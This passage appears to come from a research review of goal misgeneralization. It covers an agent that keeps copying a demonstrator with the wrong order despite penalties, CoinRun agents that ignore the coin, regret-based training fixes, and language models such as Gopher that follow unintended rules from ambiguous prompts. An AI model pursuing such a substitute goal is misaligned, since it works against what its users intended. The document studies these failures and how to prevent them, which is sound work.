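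Like the agent that later followed bad partners, this one had a memory and received its own past reward. Training can therefore teach this kind of network to treat a penalty as information about the order, at least with four spheres in an empty world. The developers did not see such experimenting in agents that had not first learned to copy. They describe copying as a bridge to experimenting, since an agent that can already complete rewarded laps has something to improve on.

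### How the curriculum prevents the fourth phase

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* explains that the developers avoided the fourth phase, in which the agent becomes independent, for "expediency", because they were studying copying. It adds that copying stays rewarding only while the expert knows something the agent cannot easily find out. The developers therefore had to keep the tasks hard enough that the agent still needed the expert.

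The first curriculum varied only the size of the world. Training began in worlds 16 metres across. Each time the metric rose above 0.8, the curriculum raised the maximum size by a metre, up to 37 metres. The metric climbed to nearly 1, as before, but then stayed above 0.7 for the rest of the run, and the agent never reached the fourth phase.

For MEDAL-ADR, the curriculum controlled seven settings: the size of the world, two settings for bumpiness, the density of two kinds of obstacle, the speed of the bot, and how often the bot appeared or vanished. The training system regularly ran the three versions of the task needed for the metric, with one setting at the edge of its current range. It widened that range if the metric was above 0.85 and narrowed it if the metric was below 0.75. Training took more than 300 hours, with roughly the first 100 spent on a small set of simple tasks.

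However, the metric can fall either because tasks have become too hard for the agent to copy the expert or because the agent no longer needs the expert. In both cases, the rule narrows the range, which makes the tasks easier. That would help a struggling agent, but it would make an independent agent rely on the expert even less. The method seems to work because the range starts widening in the third phase, so harder worlds arrive before the agent has learned to solve the current ones alone.

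The partner also becomes less dependable as training goes on, but only by vanishing more often or moving at a different speed. None of the seven settings makes it visit the spheres in a wrong order.

The developers then chose one version of the agent from the training run for their analyses, using criteria that included an average metric of at least 0.80. By the inequality above, if that agent did not outscore the bot, it earned at most about a fifth of the expert's score when alone in tasks at the edge of its training range. The agent also fails to solve the task in a plot of one episode without a partner. The curriculum had thus selected an agent that was good at copying but poor at exploring.

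### Evidence that the agent copies

An agent might do better near a partner without learning from it. Seeing a partner could, for example, prompt it to start moving between spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues ruled this out with a method from animal research, first used with budgerigars in the 1960s. The experimenter chooses a task with two equally good solutions, demonstrates one, and checks whether the subject uses that one.

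In GoalCycle3D, the two solutions are the two directions round the cycle. The researchers ran pairs of episodes in which the expert went in opposite directions. Over 1,000 trials, every correct lap the agent completed went in the direction of the demonstration. An agent that ignored the demonstrated direction would have matched it about half the time.

The test counts only complete and correct laps, so it measures which solution the agent copies, not how often it succeeds. Both directions earn the same reward. An agent that pursues reward and trusts its partner would match the expert perfectly, and so would an agent whose goal is to copy its partner.

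The copying is also robust. The agent's training episodes lasted 1,800 steps, but it kept scoring well for several more stretches of 900 steps after the expert had left. It could learn from recordings of a human player, who hesitated at the start and varied the route from lap to lap, although all the recordings came from one member of the team. In the five-sphere games of *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the researchers also added random noise to the bot's movements, which the agent had not encountered in training. The agent could still learn and remember the order with up to 30% noise, and it could still succeed by following the bot at 50%.

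This robustness is useful with a clumsy expert, because the agent should keep following a partner that makes occasional mistakes, but it is harmful when the partner has the wrong order. To tell the two apart, an agent has to check whether its partner's route earns points over several spheres, and nothing in training rewarded it for doing so.

### A wrong partner that leaves

The two teams tested bad partners in different ways. In the developers' test, the bot shows a wrong route for the first half of an episode and then disappears. The agent follows the bot while it is present, then keeps repeating the wrong route alone.

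The second half is more informative because the agent can no longer see a partner, so a rule of staying close to the partner cannot explain what it does. It must have stored something from the demonstration and kept using it despite the penalties. If it has an unintended goal, that goal has to be something like "reproduce the demonstration", because "stay with the partner" would not explain what it does after the partner leaves. Bhoopchand and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their agents memorise a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres, and that moving the spheres when the expert leaves would show which.

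The evidence for this behaviour is a plot and a video of a single episode. The researchers generated the plot's data as they went and did not log it. They also do not report how often the agent repeats a wrong route. They call the result "unsurprising" because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, and they suggest training with more varied partners (see the next section).

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* also plots an episode in which the bot stays throughout, but is right for the first 900 steps and wrong afterwards. The agent keeps following it and loses points. This case is harder to explain by a lack of evidence about the order, because the agent had already been earning points with the correct order for half an episode when the bot changed its route. If the bot had vanished at that point, the agent could have carried on with that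 order, as it does in the tests of memory.

That does not show that the agent has a wrong goal. In training, the order never changed during an episode, and the bot was never wrong about it. When the bot and the remembered order disagree, one of these two regularities no longer holds. An agent that is certain its partner is right could conclude that the order has changed. This is again only one episode, so it might not be typical.

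### An anti-expert that stays

Shah and colleagues tested the trained agent with a partner that stayed for the whole episode. The partner was an expert, a bot that acts at random, or an anti-expert. Each pairing played in 100 randomly generated worlds, 32 metres across, with obstacles and five spheres.

The agent kept following its partner when that partner was the anti-expert, and it scored far worse than a random policy. A large gap is inevitable under the rules, because a random policy seldom reaches a sphere, while a competent follower keeps reaching spheres and loses a point at nearly all of them. Being good at crossing the terrain and keeping up with the bot makes the agent lose more points.

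Shah and colleagues describe the behavior they would have wanted. The agent follows the bot to a yellow sphere and then to a purple one, receives a penalty at the purple sphere, and starts looking for the order itself. Such an agent would stop following the bot after one penalty, while the Bayesian agent in the previous section needed three or four when it began with a slight suspicion of its partner. The trained agent received many more penalties than that and still kept following the bot.

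This test is stronger than the developers' plots because it covers 100 worlds per partner and compares partners under the same conditions. However, the version of the agent that the developers analysed had trained in worlds between 20 and 26 metres across. In larger and more cluttered worlds, it could still follow almost perfectly but was much worse at remembering. If Shah and colleagues used the same version, the agent depended on its partner even more than usual in their worlds. World size cannot explain the difference between an expert and an anti-expert, since both played in the same kind of world, but it might make the agent less likely to leave its partner.

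### Could the agent have done better?

Shah and colleagues contrast the anti-expert with the upside-down observations described earlier, which took away the agent's skills. With an anti-expert, the agent still avoids obstacles, tracks a moving partner and enters one sphere after another, so poor perception or movement cannot explain the failure.

The comparison is less informative about exploration. Flipping the observations disrupts everything the agent does, so it cannot show whether an agent with normal observations can find an order by trial. The developers' evidence suggests that it can't, since their agent failed when it was alone from the start, and their curriculum kept it in a range where it had to do badly alone.

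The agent's failure with an anti-expert fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization only if someone could quickly tune the agent to find the order itself. If nobody could, part of the failure is a capability failure. Quick tuning seems plausible, because more training in a simple world can move an agent from copying to experimenting. But the agent that changed in this way had never gone through the long curriculum, and neither team reports trying to tune MEDAL-ADR like this.

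A lack of exploration skill also cannot explain all of the loss. An agent that does not know how to find the order could stop moving after the first few penalties and lose only a few points. The agent in the experiment can avoid a sphere, since it does so whenever the bot's route leads elsewhere. So even if it could not do the intended task well, it could easily have done much better than it did.

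### What a penalty meant in training

The agent's training history may explain why penalties did not stop it from following the anti-expert. The explanation below is inferred from the training set-up, and neither team has tested it.

The expert always had the right order, so a penalty was a reason for the agent to rely on the expert more. If the agent received a penalty while the expert was visible, it had usually copied badly, perhaps by taking a shortcut through the wrong sphere or losing sight of the expert behind an obstacle. The best response was to get back behind the expert and follow it more carefully. If the expert was hidden, the agent had probably forgotten the order, and the best response was to follow the expert again when it reappeared.

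Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that lead to more reward, so it could have taught the agent to follow more closely after a penalty. With an anti-expert, that response leads to another penalty, and the agent follows more closely again. Such an agent would be using its reward input throughout, and concluding from each penalty that it should follow more closely, which was correct in every training episode.

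A simpler possibility is that training taught the network to ignore the last reward as an input whenever a partner is in view. While an expert is visible, its route already provides everything the agent needs to know about the order, so the reward adds little. Penalties would then not change the agent's tendency to follow the anti-expert, whereas on the first account they would strengthen it. Measuring the distance between the agent and the anti-expert before and after each penalty would help to distinguish the two explanations.

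Either way, the agent's receiving its reward as an input is weaker evidence than it seems. A run of penalties means that the partner is wrong to a reader who knows the rules, but it could mean something else to a network whose partners were always right. An agent from the fourth phase would have learned a different response, because a penalty during its own experiments meant that it had guessed the wrong order.

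### What the experiments left out

Neither team reports what happens when the reward input is removed or replaced with a constant. If the agent still followed an anti-expert in exactly the same way, that would show the penalties were not affecting its behaviour. The tests cover partners that are right throughout, wrong throughout, random, or right for half an episode and then wrong, but not one that makes a mistake at every third or fourth sphere. The developers found individual neurons that track the partner's presence and the agent's arrival at a sphere, but neither team reports looking for one that tracks the partner's reliability.

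The most useful missing test would pair an anti-expert with an agent from the fourth phase. That agent can find the order without help, so a lack of exploration skill could not explain why it followed the anti-expert. If it left the anti-expert after a few penalties, MEDAL-ADR's behaviour would look like a result of its curriculum, which kept it from learning to explore. If it kept following, the skill would not be enough, and the agent would have put copying ahead of a method it could use well.

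The test would need an independent agent trained on at least five spheres. The developers' example of the four phases used four. In a cycle of four, each sphere has two correct neighbours and one wrong successor, the sphere opposite it, so an anti-expert could only go back and forth between two spheres. That is a far less convincing demonstration than a full lap in the wrong order.

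## Training with unreliable demonstrators and varied rewards

The agent that follows an anti-expert had met only good partners in training, so the natural remedy is to train it with bad ones as well. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* suggests adding noisy experts and experts whose objectives differ from the agent's. The developers hypothesised that the agent would then acquire selective social learning, meaning that it would copy reliable demonstrators and ignore or test unreliable ones. In the 2023 version, Bhoopchand and colleagues still present this only as a proposal. The best evidence on whether it would work comes from simpler games, in which researchers added the missing cases to training and measured how many were needed.

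### Noisy partners and partners with other aims

The agent would learn to keep following a noisy expert after an occasional penalty, and to stop following a partner with a different objective when the penalties continue.

Training with noisy experts but no anti-experts could even make the agent slower to leave an anti-expert. In the earlier Bayesian example, an agent following an expert got a penalty at 1% of spheres. If noisy experts raise that to 30%, each penalty multiplies the odds of an anti-expert by only 0.99/0.3 = 3.3. An agent that starts from odds of one in a million then needs twelve penalties in a row, instead of three or four, before an anti-expert becomes the more likely explanation. But if one training partner in ten is an anti-expert, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and two penalties are enough.

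A selective learner could also learn from a bad partner. Suppose the rewarded order is the cycle A, B, C, D, E. Five pairs of spheres are then not neighbours, and an anti-expert that walks A, C, E, B, D and back to A shows all five. An agent that has recognised the anti-expert could stand still for one lap, watch without losing more points, and conclude that the remaining five pairs form the rewarded cycle.

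### What the developers measured about reliability

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes some of its ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient at a time) as exploring how the expert's reliability affects learning. These experiments vary whether the agent can see the expert, comparing an expert that is never there, one that is always visible, and one that comes and goes.

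The agent whose partner was always visible learned faster because it could rely on the partner, but it could no longer solve the task once the partner left. The agent whose partner came and went learned more slowly but could still solve the task alone. This is encouraging for the proposal, since practice with one kind of unreliability taught the agent to cope with it. But an agent can see that its partner has vanished, whereas it has to infer from its rewards that its partner is wrong.

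The developers also varied the bot's behavior after training. In flat, empty worlds with five spheres, they let the bot demonstrate for 900 steps and then hid it for another 900. They divided the agent's total reward by what a noise-free expert earns in the first half, so an agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 1, and one that also remembers the route perfectly scores 2. The agent remembered the route consistently across a range of bot speeds and rates of vanishing. It also tolerated random movements by the bot, although above 50% noise the bot's route became too erratic to be useful.

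These numbers measure tolerance, which is only half of selective learning. An agent can do well in all of these tests without ever doubting its partner.

The developers suggest that one neuron in the agent's network, which tracks the agent's arrival at a sphere, reflects an expectation of reward. A penalty weakened this neuron's response when the agent was alone, but not when it was with a noisy expert. This fits the idea, raised in the previous section, that training taught the network to disregard penalties while a partner is in view. The evidence is weak because it comes from one neuron in a few plotted episodes, and the rest of the network might still have used the penalties.

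### Other agents trained with partners

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes several earlier efforts to train agents to learn from partners. Borsa and colleagues (2017) put agents in a grid maze with an expert that went to the goal. Agents trained in a four-room maze could follow the expert through a nine-room maze. When they withheld the expert for part of training, the agent learned to solve the nine-room maze on its own. Ndousse and colleagues (2020) introduced the flat, grid-based game on which GoalCycle3D builds. Their agents learned from experts and did better on hard exploration problems than agents trained alone, but could not remember a demonstration after the expert left.

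According to that account, both teams varied whether an expert was present, so these results also concern the expert's availability. They suggest that an expert's absence can lead an agent to act more independently, which a selective learner must be able to do as a fallback.

Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the cooperative cooking game Overcooked with partners of varying quality. The partners were other agents, including versions saved earlier in their training, which were presumably less skilled. The trained agent cooperated well with humans. But players in Overcooked share a reward, so even an unskilled partner has no separate goal that could mislead the agent. Woodward and colleagues (2020) trained an agent with partners that preferred different objects, but its task was to help with whatever the partner preferred, so it never had a reason to disregard a partner.

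### How little variation was enough in CoinRun

CoinRun is a cleaner test of whether adding the missing cases to training repairs a goal, because researchers can move the coin and leave the rest of the game unchanged. Shah and colleagues repeated Langosco and colleagues' experiment, and their agent also ran to the end of the level and typically ignored the coin. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's reward hardly changed, so the rewards it did earn came from bumping into the coin on its way.

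Next, they trained new agents with the coin in a range of positions. Agents that had seen it only in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected it anywhere in the level. Each result is an average over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

The 20% refers to the length of the level, not the share of levels. Shah and colleagues chose positions in steps of 10%, so the coin was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way through the level, and in about two-thirds of training levels it was short of the end. "Run to the end" was therefore often a slightly worse rule than "get the coin", although many of those coins lay close to the agent's path.

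The game with apples, shields and monsters gave a similar result. An agent trained on 25-step episodes had preferred shields too strongly, but an agent trained on 100-step episodes sometimes experienced a world without monsters. In 200-step test episodes, this second agent behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

In both games, a modest amount of the right variation corrected behaviour well outside its range. But the agents in those games have a fixed task and no partner. For the navigation agent, the variation would have to change how it infers its task. That is probably harder, because the agent would also have to learn what to do once it stops following its partner.

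### How rare the informative cases can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures how rare *distinguishing* levels can be before training fails. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for a substitute goal performs poorly on the true goal in that level. In one of the paper's games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing, because a mouse that goes to the corner misses the cheese.

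Including distinguishing levels in training may not be enough if they are rare. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the total for each level lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops somewhat short of the optimum, say within ε of it, so if α ≤ ε, it may stop at a mouse that ignores the cheese. This argument doesn't show that training will stop there, because it doesn't consider which policies training tends to find.

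The proposed remedy changes the training objective by choosing levels according to the policy's *regret*, which is the best achievable score in a level minus the policy's own score. Instead of sampling levels from a fixed distribution, an automated "adversary" finds levels where the current policy has high regret and trains it on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its policy has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary presents more of these mazes until the mouse changes its behaviour.

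This objective has a guarantee when the policy can see the whole level, because some policy then has zero regret on every level. If a policy's regret is at most ε on every level, its average regret is at most ε on any mixture of levels, however much the mixture differs from training.

Across the experiments, distinguishing levels made up between one in 100,000 and one in ten of the training levels, and all of the test levels. The table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels needed in training for the policy to pursue the true goal.

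| Game | Substitute goal | Random sampling | Regret-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | 10% | 1% was enough for every method, and less for some |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | 1% | Less than 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 10% | Depends on how well the method estimates regret |

The same study cites Langosco and colleagues, who found that 2% of such levels was enough for CoinRun and did not try smaller shares. The share required under ordinary random sampling thus differs by a factor of ten between fairly similar games, and a designer could not calculate it in advance from the argument above. The failure was also gradual. In tests that moved the cheese around a single maze, better methods or larger shares produced policies that found it in more positions.

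The regret-based methods differ in how they find levels. The simpler one draws levels at random, estimates the policy's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret to train on again. It can only reuse levels it has already drawn. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept. When ACCEL had the exact best score for each level, it produced the intended behaviour in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including one in 100,000. If its changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, it could succeed even when the original training levels contained none.

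Usually, nobody knows the best achievable score in a level, so the methods have to estimate it, for instance as the highest score the agent has ever had there. In the game with keys and chests, this estimate made ACCEL do worse than random sampling. Distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so the agent seldom gets a high score by luck. Its highest score so far is then below the best achievable one, which makes its regret look small, and the adversary passes over these levels.

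### Treating the partner as part of the level

These results suggest a way to train the navigation agent, although the calculation below is an untested extrapolation. By the earlier estimate, an agent that followed an anti-expert would score about −22 in a world where an expert scores about 23. Its regret would therefore be about 45 points, compared with almost none when it follows an expert closely. An adversary that could choose the partner would quickly choose the anti-expert.

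Under random sampling, the agent has more incentive to learn not to follow bad partners when they are more common. If one partner in a hundred is an anti-expert, following every partner loses an average of about half a point per episode. If one in ten is, the average loss is 4.5 points, which training is much more likely to correct.

Estimating regret from the agent's own best score would be a mistake here. An agent that always follows will score about −22 every time it meets an anti-expert, so its best score will be no better than its latest, and its estimated regret will be close to zero. If it then learns to stand still, the estimate will fall to zero again, although an agent that found the order could earn far more. Subtracting the agent's score from the expert bot's would give a good estimate of regret instead. The expert bot knows the order, and the developers already recorded its score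 in each task to calculate their cultural transmission metric.

Even then, the guarantee would be weaker than in the mazes, because the agent cannot see the order or what kind of partner it has. It has to lose a few points to find out, so no policy has zero regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes a version of the guarantee for such cases, which allows for the smallest worst-case regret that any policy could achieve. The adversary might also favour large, cluttered worlds in which the agent has high regret because it gets lost. Training would then improve the agent's navigation more than its judgement of partners.

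### Agents that infer the order from reward

An agent without a partner can still be misled, through its reward input. The agent in the fourth phase of the developers' first experiment finds the order by trying spheres and seeing which ones are rewarded. In training, +1 always meant a correct step. If someone reversed the sign of that input at test time and left the true score unchanged, an agent that still took +1 to mean a correct step would avoid the right spheres and seek out the wrong ones. The reversed input would mislead it much as an anti-expert misleads the copying agent.

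Varied training could in principle teach the agent to check whether its reward input is reversed. The first sphere of an episode always earns +1, so an agent trained with the sign reversed in half of its episodes could enter any sphere, see whether the input is +1 or −1, and interpret later rewards accordingly. Random errors would be harder to detect. If each reading has a 10% chance of being reversed, one reading changes the odds that a step was correct by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the agent would need to repeat some steps. At 50%, the readings would contain no information, so no amount of training would help.

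These are predictions about what the best policy would do. As with partners, training a network only on accurate rewards puts no pressure on it to learn any of this behavior.

### Robots that receive an instruction as well

A system that also receives a written instruction could check a demonstration against it. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Any2Act*, trained a robot policy that receives a demonstration, a written instruction and the robot's current camera views, and whose weights stay fixed when it gets a new task. Given a single demonstration, it succeeded in 57.5% of attempts at tasks it had not seen in training, compared with at most 19.7% for earlier policies of this kind. Performance dropped sharply without the demonstration, so the policy relies on it.

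Ren and colleagues train the policy on 1.2 million recordings of real robots performing 10,000 tasks. They pair any two recordings of the same task and use one as the demonstration for the other. The rooms, objects and positions differ between the two, which teaches the policy to adapt a demonstration instead of replaying it. But the task is always the same, so the demonstration and the instruction should agree apart from labelling errors. "Do what the instruction describes" and "do what the demonstration shows" therefore both fit the training data, and only cases where the instruction and the demonstration conflict can distinguish these two rules.

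The policy also uses a tracker to recover from mistakes. The tracker compares the robot's camera images with the demonstration to measure the robot's progress. If the robot drops an object and the scene looks like an earlier stage, the tracker returns to that stage and the robot repeats the step. Because the tracker checks the robot against the demonstration, it would help the robot complete the wrong task if the demonstration showed the wrong task. Any protection would have to come from the instruction.

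The informative test is therefore to show the robot one task while instructing it to do another, and to record how often it completes each. A low success rate on the instructed task alone would not show that the robot was following the demonstration, because a robot confused by the conflict might complete neither task.

### Variation that nobody foresees

The main objection to diverse training, which Shah and colleagues raise themselves, is that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity. They point out that people fail at this even in image classification, where one algorithm for assessing skin lesions was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Other features never vary during training. In a hypothetical example, an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's dinners before the COVID-19 pandemic keeps booking restaurants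 during the pandemic, when she would prefer a video call.

The experiments address part of this objection. Designers don't have to cover a whole range of variation, since training with coins in the last fifth of a level was enough for the policy to handle coins in the rest of it. With regret-based training, they don't have to guess the substitute goal either, because the adversary looks for any level where the policy does badly.

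They still have to make the relevant variation possible. None of the seven settings in the navigation agent's curriculum produces a partner with the wrong order, so a better search through them would not have found one. Regret-based training also needs a reward that is correct in unusual cases. GoalCycle3D meets that condition because its scoring rule applies to every route, but a reward based on human judgement might be least reliable in those cases.

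Designers could easily add "the partner may be wrong" as an eighth setting, but partners can be wrong in many ways. If every partner in training is either right or wrong for the whole episode, an agent could learn to test its partner during the first lap and trust it completely after that. This rule would do very well in training but fail with the bot that is right for 900 steps and wrong afterwards. CoinRun gives some reason to hope that an agent would learn a more general rule, such as following a partner only while that earns points. Designers would have to test this with kinds of bad partner that they kept out of training.

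The system could also keep learning after deployment, so that unforeseen cases become training data when they occur. Shah and colleagues tried this in a small game in which an agent earns a point for each tree it chops and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. Once it became competent, it cut down almost every tree and earned close to nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. When they set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent destroyed all the trees and could never recover.

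## Language models given examples that fit more than one task

Anyone can change a language model's examples by editing the prompt, whereas changing what a game-playing agent has learned requires retraining it. But prompts usually hold only a few examples, which often fit more than one task. In the best-known case, the prompt showed Gopher examples of evaluating expressions by first asking for the values of the unknown variables. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question, such as what the value of 6 was.

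### The arithmetic experiment

In a typical example dialogue from Shah and colleagues, a person asks for the value of *j* + *o* − 6, and the computer asks what *j* is, asks what *o* is, and then gives the result. All ten dialogues in each prompt had exactly two unknown letters, with values between −9 and 9 to keep the arithmetic simple. The researchers then gave Gopher new expressions with zero to three unknown letters, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

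At each turn, the researchers measured the probabilities that Gopher would continue with a question ("What's ...") and with "The answer is ...". For an expression with *N* unknowns, the first *N* replies should be questions and the next should be the answer. Gopher generalized correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked redundant questions. Given 9 − 8, for example, it asked for the value of 8 and, after being told 8, correctly answered 1.

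The correct generalization concerns when Gopher should ask questions, so its arithmetic errors are a separate matter. In one sampled dialogue, it showed a capability failure when it asked for *u* in 6 + *u*, received −4, and answered −4 instead of 2. The redundant questions are a different kind of mistake, because in all three sampled dialogues without unknowns they only added an unnecessary turn, and Gopher's final answer was still right.

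### Which rules fit the ten dialogues

Many rules fit all ten dialogues. The table gives the number of questions that four of them call for.

| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each unknown, then answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The same, but always ask at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask exactly two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask for each unknown, up to two | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

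The dialogues in the prompt all have two unknowns, a case where the rules agree. Gopher's behaviour matches the second row of the table. It asked one question when there was one unknown, which rules out "exactly two", and three questions when there were three, which rules out "up to two". Only an expression without unknowns can separate the intended rule from "always ask at least once", the goal that Shah and colleagues attribute to Gopher.

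In every example, the computer's second reply is another question, but in the sampled dialogues without unknowns, Gopher's second reply was the answer. So Gopher was also not copying the examples turn by turn.

The examples do contain some evidence against asking "What's 6?". In the prompt that Shah and colleagues print, at least half of the expressions include a plain number, such as the 3 in −3 − *f* + *q*, and the computer never asks for its value. But the computer's first reply is always a question, so Gopher could not follow both patterns when given 6 + 2, which has no variables. The intended behaviour was to answer at once, without opening with a question, but Gopher kept the opening question and asked about a number.

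### The written description

The examples were ambiguous, but the full prompt was much less so. It began by describing a computer that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asks for any unknown values, and gives the result once it has them all. Under this description, the computer should answer 6 + 2 immediately.

The ten dialogues fit both "ask for each unknown" and "always ask at least once", so only Gopher's prior and the description could determine which rule Gopher followed. Either the prior strongly favoured asking a question first, or the description had little effect.

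The experiment doesn't show which. Running the same ten dialogues without the description would measure the description's effect. Adding an eleventh dialogue with no unknowns would show whether Gopher can easily do the intended task, an ability that the definition of goal misgeneralization requires.

### How the researchers found the example

The researchers thought that a model whose task always required gathering information might learn to gather it for its own sake. They recall that the experiment worked immediately. They also tried ideas that they left out of the paper. For example, they suspected that a model which had summarised news articles would learn that summaries should state facts about the world, and would then invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. They recall that the model sometimes did this, but that overall it behaved oddly rather than competently pursuing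 a wrong goal.

The Gopher example is a poor guide to how often such failures happen, because the researchers made the prompts ambiguous on purpose and kept the cases in which the model behaved coherently. We can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many ideas they tried, and even that rate would describe only prompts designed to cause failures. The abandoned attempt suggests that unfamiliar inputs may also produce incoherent behaviour, which would not count as goal misgeneralization.

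### Which feature a model follows when two fit

A more systematic approach is to construct many ambiguous prompts and count how often a model follows each rule. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They tested two versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3: Davinci, which had only been pretrained on text, and Text-Davinci-002, which had also been trained to follow instructions.

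Each prompt contained sixteen labelled texts. In one case, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. The researchers tested the model on texts for which sentiment and topic imply different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. If the model labels 90% of these texts by sentiment, it labels the other 10% by topic. A 50% rate means it has no overall preference.

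Davinci and Text-Davinci-002 both labeled text by sentiment far more often than by topic, length, punctuation or the presence of particular words. When the labels matched both whether one sentence follows from another and whether the text was government or fiction, Davinci used the type of text in 88% of tests and Text-Davinci-002 in only 29%. For comments that might be toxic, neither model used one feature clearly more often than another.

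The same ambiguous examples can lead two models to opposite tasks. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have exposed Text-Davinci-002 to similar tasks. If so, when examples are ambiguous, the model performs a task familiar from its training. This is often the task the user wants, because people tend to ask for familiar tasks.

### Steering a model towards the less obvious task

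Si and colleagues also tried to make the models follow the less obvious feature, such as length or punctuation. They compared four changes to the prompt:

- labels with meaningful names, such as "short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1
- a written instruction to use the intended feature
- a short explanation after each example
- new examples in place of half of the old ones, with labels that fit only the intended feature

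The table gives the share of tests in which each model followed the intended feature, averaged over features and datasets.

| Prompt | Davinci | Text-Davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful labels | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Written instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half of the examples distinguish the features | 65.5% | 51.6% |

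The instruction did not help Davinci. This makes it more plausible that Gopher, also trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, made little use of the description at the top of its prompt. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ.

The last row is harder to explain by ambiguity, because eight of the sixteen examples contradict the more obvious feature. For a Bayesian learner that expects one label in ten to be wrong, each contradictory example multiplies the odds in favour of the intended feature by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and all eight multiply them by about 43 million. Text-Davinci-002 still followed the intended feature only about half the time.

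A very strong prior could produce this result, but there are more ordinary explanations. The model may not use examples as this learner would, or it may be bad at computing the feature. Language models have difficulty judging whether a text exceeds a certain length, for instance. Si and colleagues found that models were hard to steer under all conditions towards features unrelated to meaning, such as length and shared words, but much easier to steer towards the type of text. With meaningful labels, Text-Davinci-002 followed the government-or-fiction feature in over 95% of tests. Some of the low averages may therefore reflect an inability to do the task rather than a mistake about which task was intended.

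### People given the same ambiguous prompts

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same short sentences, such as "The duck is in the canyon", each labeled X or Y. The label might depend on whether the sentence mentions an animal or on whether it mentions an outdoor place. The test set had six such features, which the researchers paired so that two always competed as the explanation for the labels.

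In one experiment, people and language models saw one example of each label and an instruction that either named the relevant feature or left it out. When the instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks. The two largest OpenAI models trained with human feedback came close, and every other model did relatively poorly, including models of similar size without that training.

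When the instruction didn't name the feature, people mostly scored about 50%, as they should with too little evidence. But they got every answer right when the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation ("may not be in the film studio"), although nothing in the examples favoured negation over the competing feature. Like the models, people resolve an ambiguous task with a bias they already have, and here it matched the intended feature.

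In another experiment, the number of examples grew to twenty. If the two features vary independently, the wrong feature still fits all *k* examples with this probability:

P(still ambiguous after *k* examples) = (1/2)^(*k* − 1)

The first example rules nothing out, because the participant doesn't know which letter stands for which value of the feature. Each later example has an even chance of contradicting the wrong feature. The probability that the wrong feature still fits every example is 50% after two examples, 12.5% after four and under 1% after eight.

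Tamkin and colleagues compared the models and human participants with an ideal learner, which guesses until only one task fits the examples and then makes no mistakes. Text-Davinci-002 did better than the human participants, but all the models did considerably worse than the ideal learner. Eight examples are almost always enough to identify the task, so later errors show a failure to use the available evidence. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling the best model superhuman, because people may have tired or lost concentration over twenty examples.

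### Training models on ambiguous prompts

Tamkin and colleagues then tested whether training on ambiguous prompts helps. They fine-tuned Davinci (updated its weights with further training) on only 272 prompts from four of the six tasks. In these prompts, two features varied and the later examples revealed which one mattered. On the other two tasks, the fine-tuned model caught up with Text-Davinci-002 and appeared to outperform it over the first eight examples.

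As a control, Davinci was also fine-tuned on similar prompts in which only one feature varied, and it did not improve. So the gain did not come from extra practice with the format. The model needed examples in which two features competed, just as the CoinRun agent needed levels in which the coin was away from the end.

The held-out tasks used new features but the same kind of template sentence, with exactly two candidate features. A model that improved on them might still do badly when a prompt is ambiguous in some other way, as Gopher's was.

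### Ambiguous examples and newer models

Tong and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two newer models from Alibaba's Qwen family. One task was to name the sport associated with a country, and the other was to name a person associated with a company. For each task, they wrote ten "identifying" examples, which point to one rule, and ten "ambiguous" ones, which fit several. For example, pairing a country with its distinctive traditional sport identifies the rule better than pairing it with a sport that is merely played there. The test questions were the same for both sets.

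| Task and model | Examples in prompt | Correct, ambiguous set | Correct, identifying set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, larger model | 2 | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| | 8 | 20.2% | 60.2% |
| Sport, smaller model | 2 | 12.2% | 17.6% |
| | 8 | 16.4% | 55.9% |
| Person, larger model | 2 | 71.3% | 94.0% |
| | 8 | 64.8% | 84.5% |
| Person, smaller model | 2 | 73.5% | 90.8% |
| | 8 | 82.0% | 99.0% |

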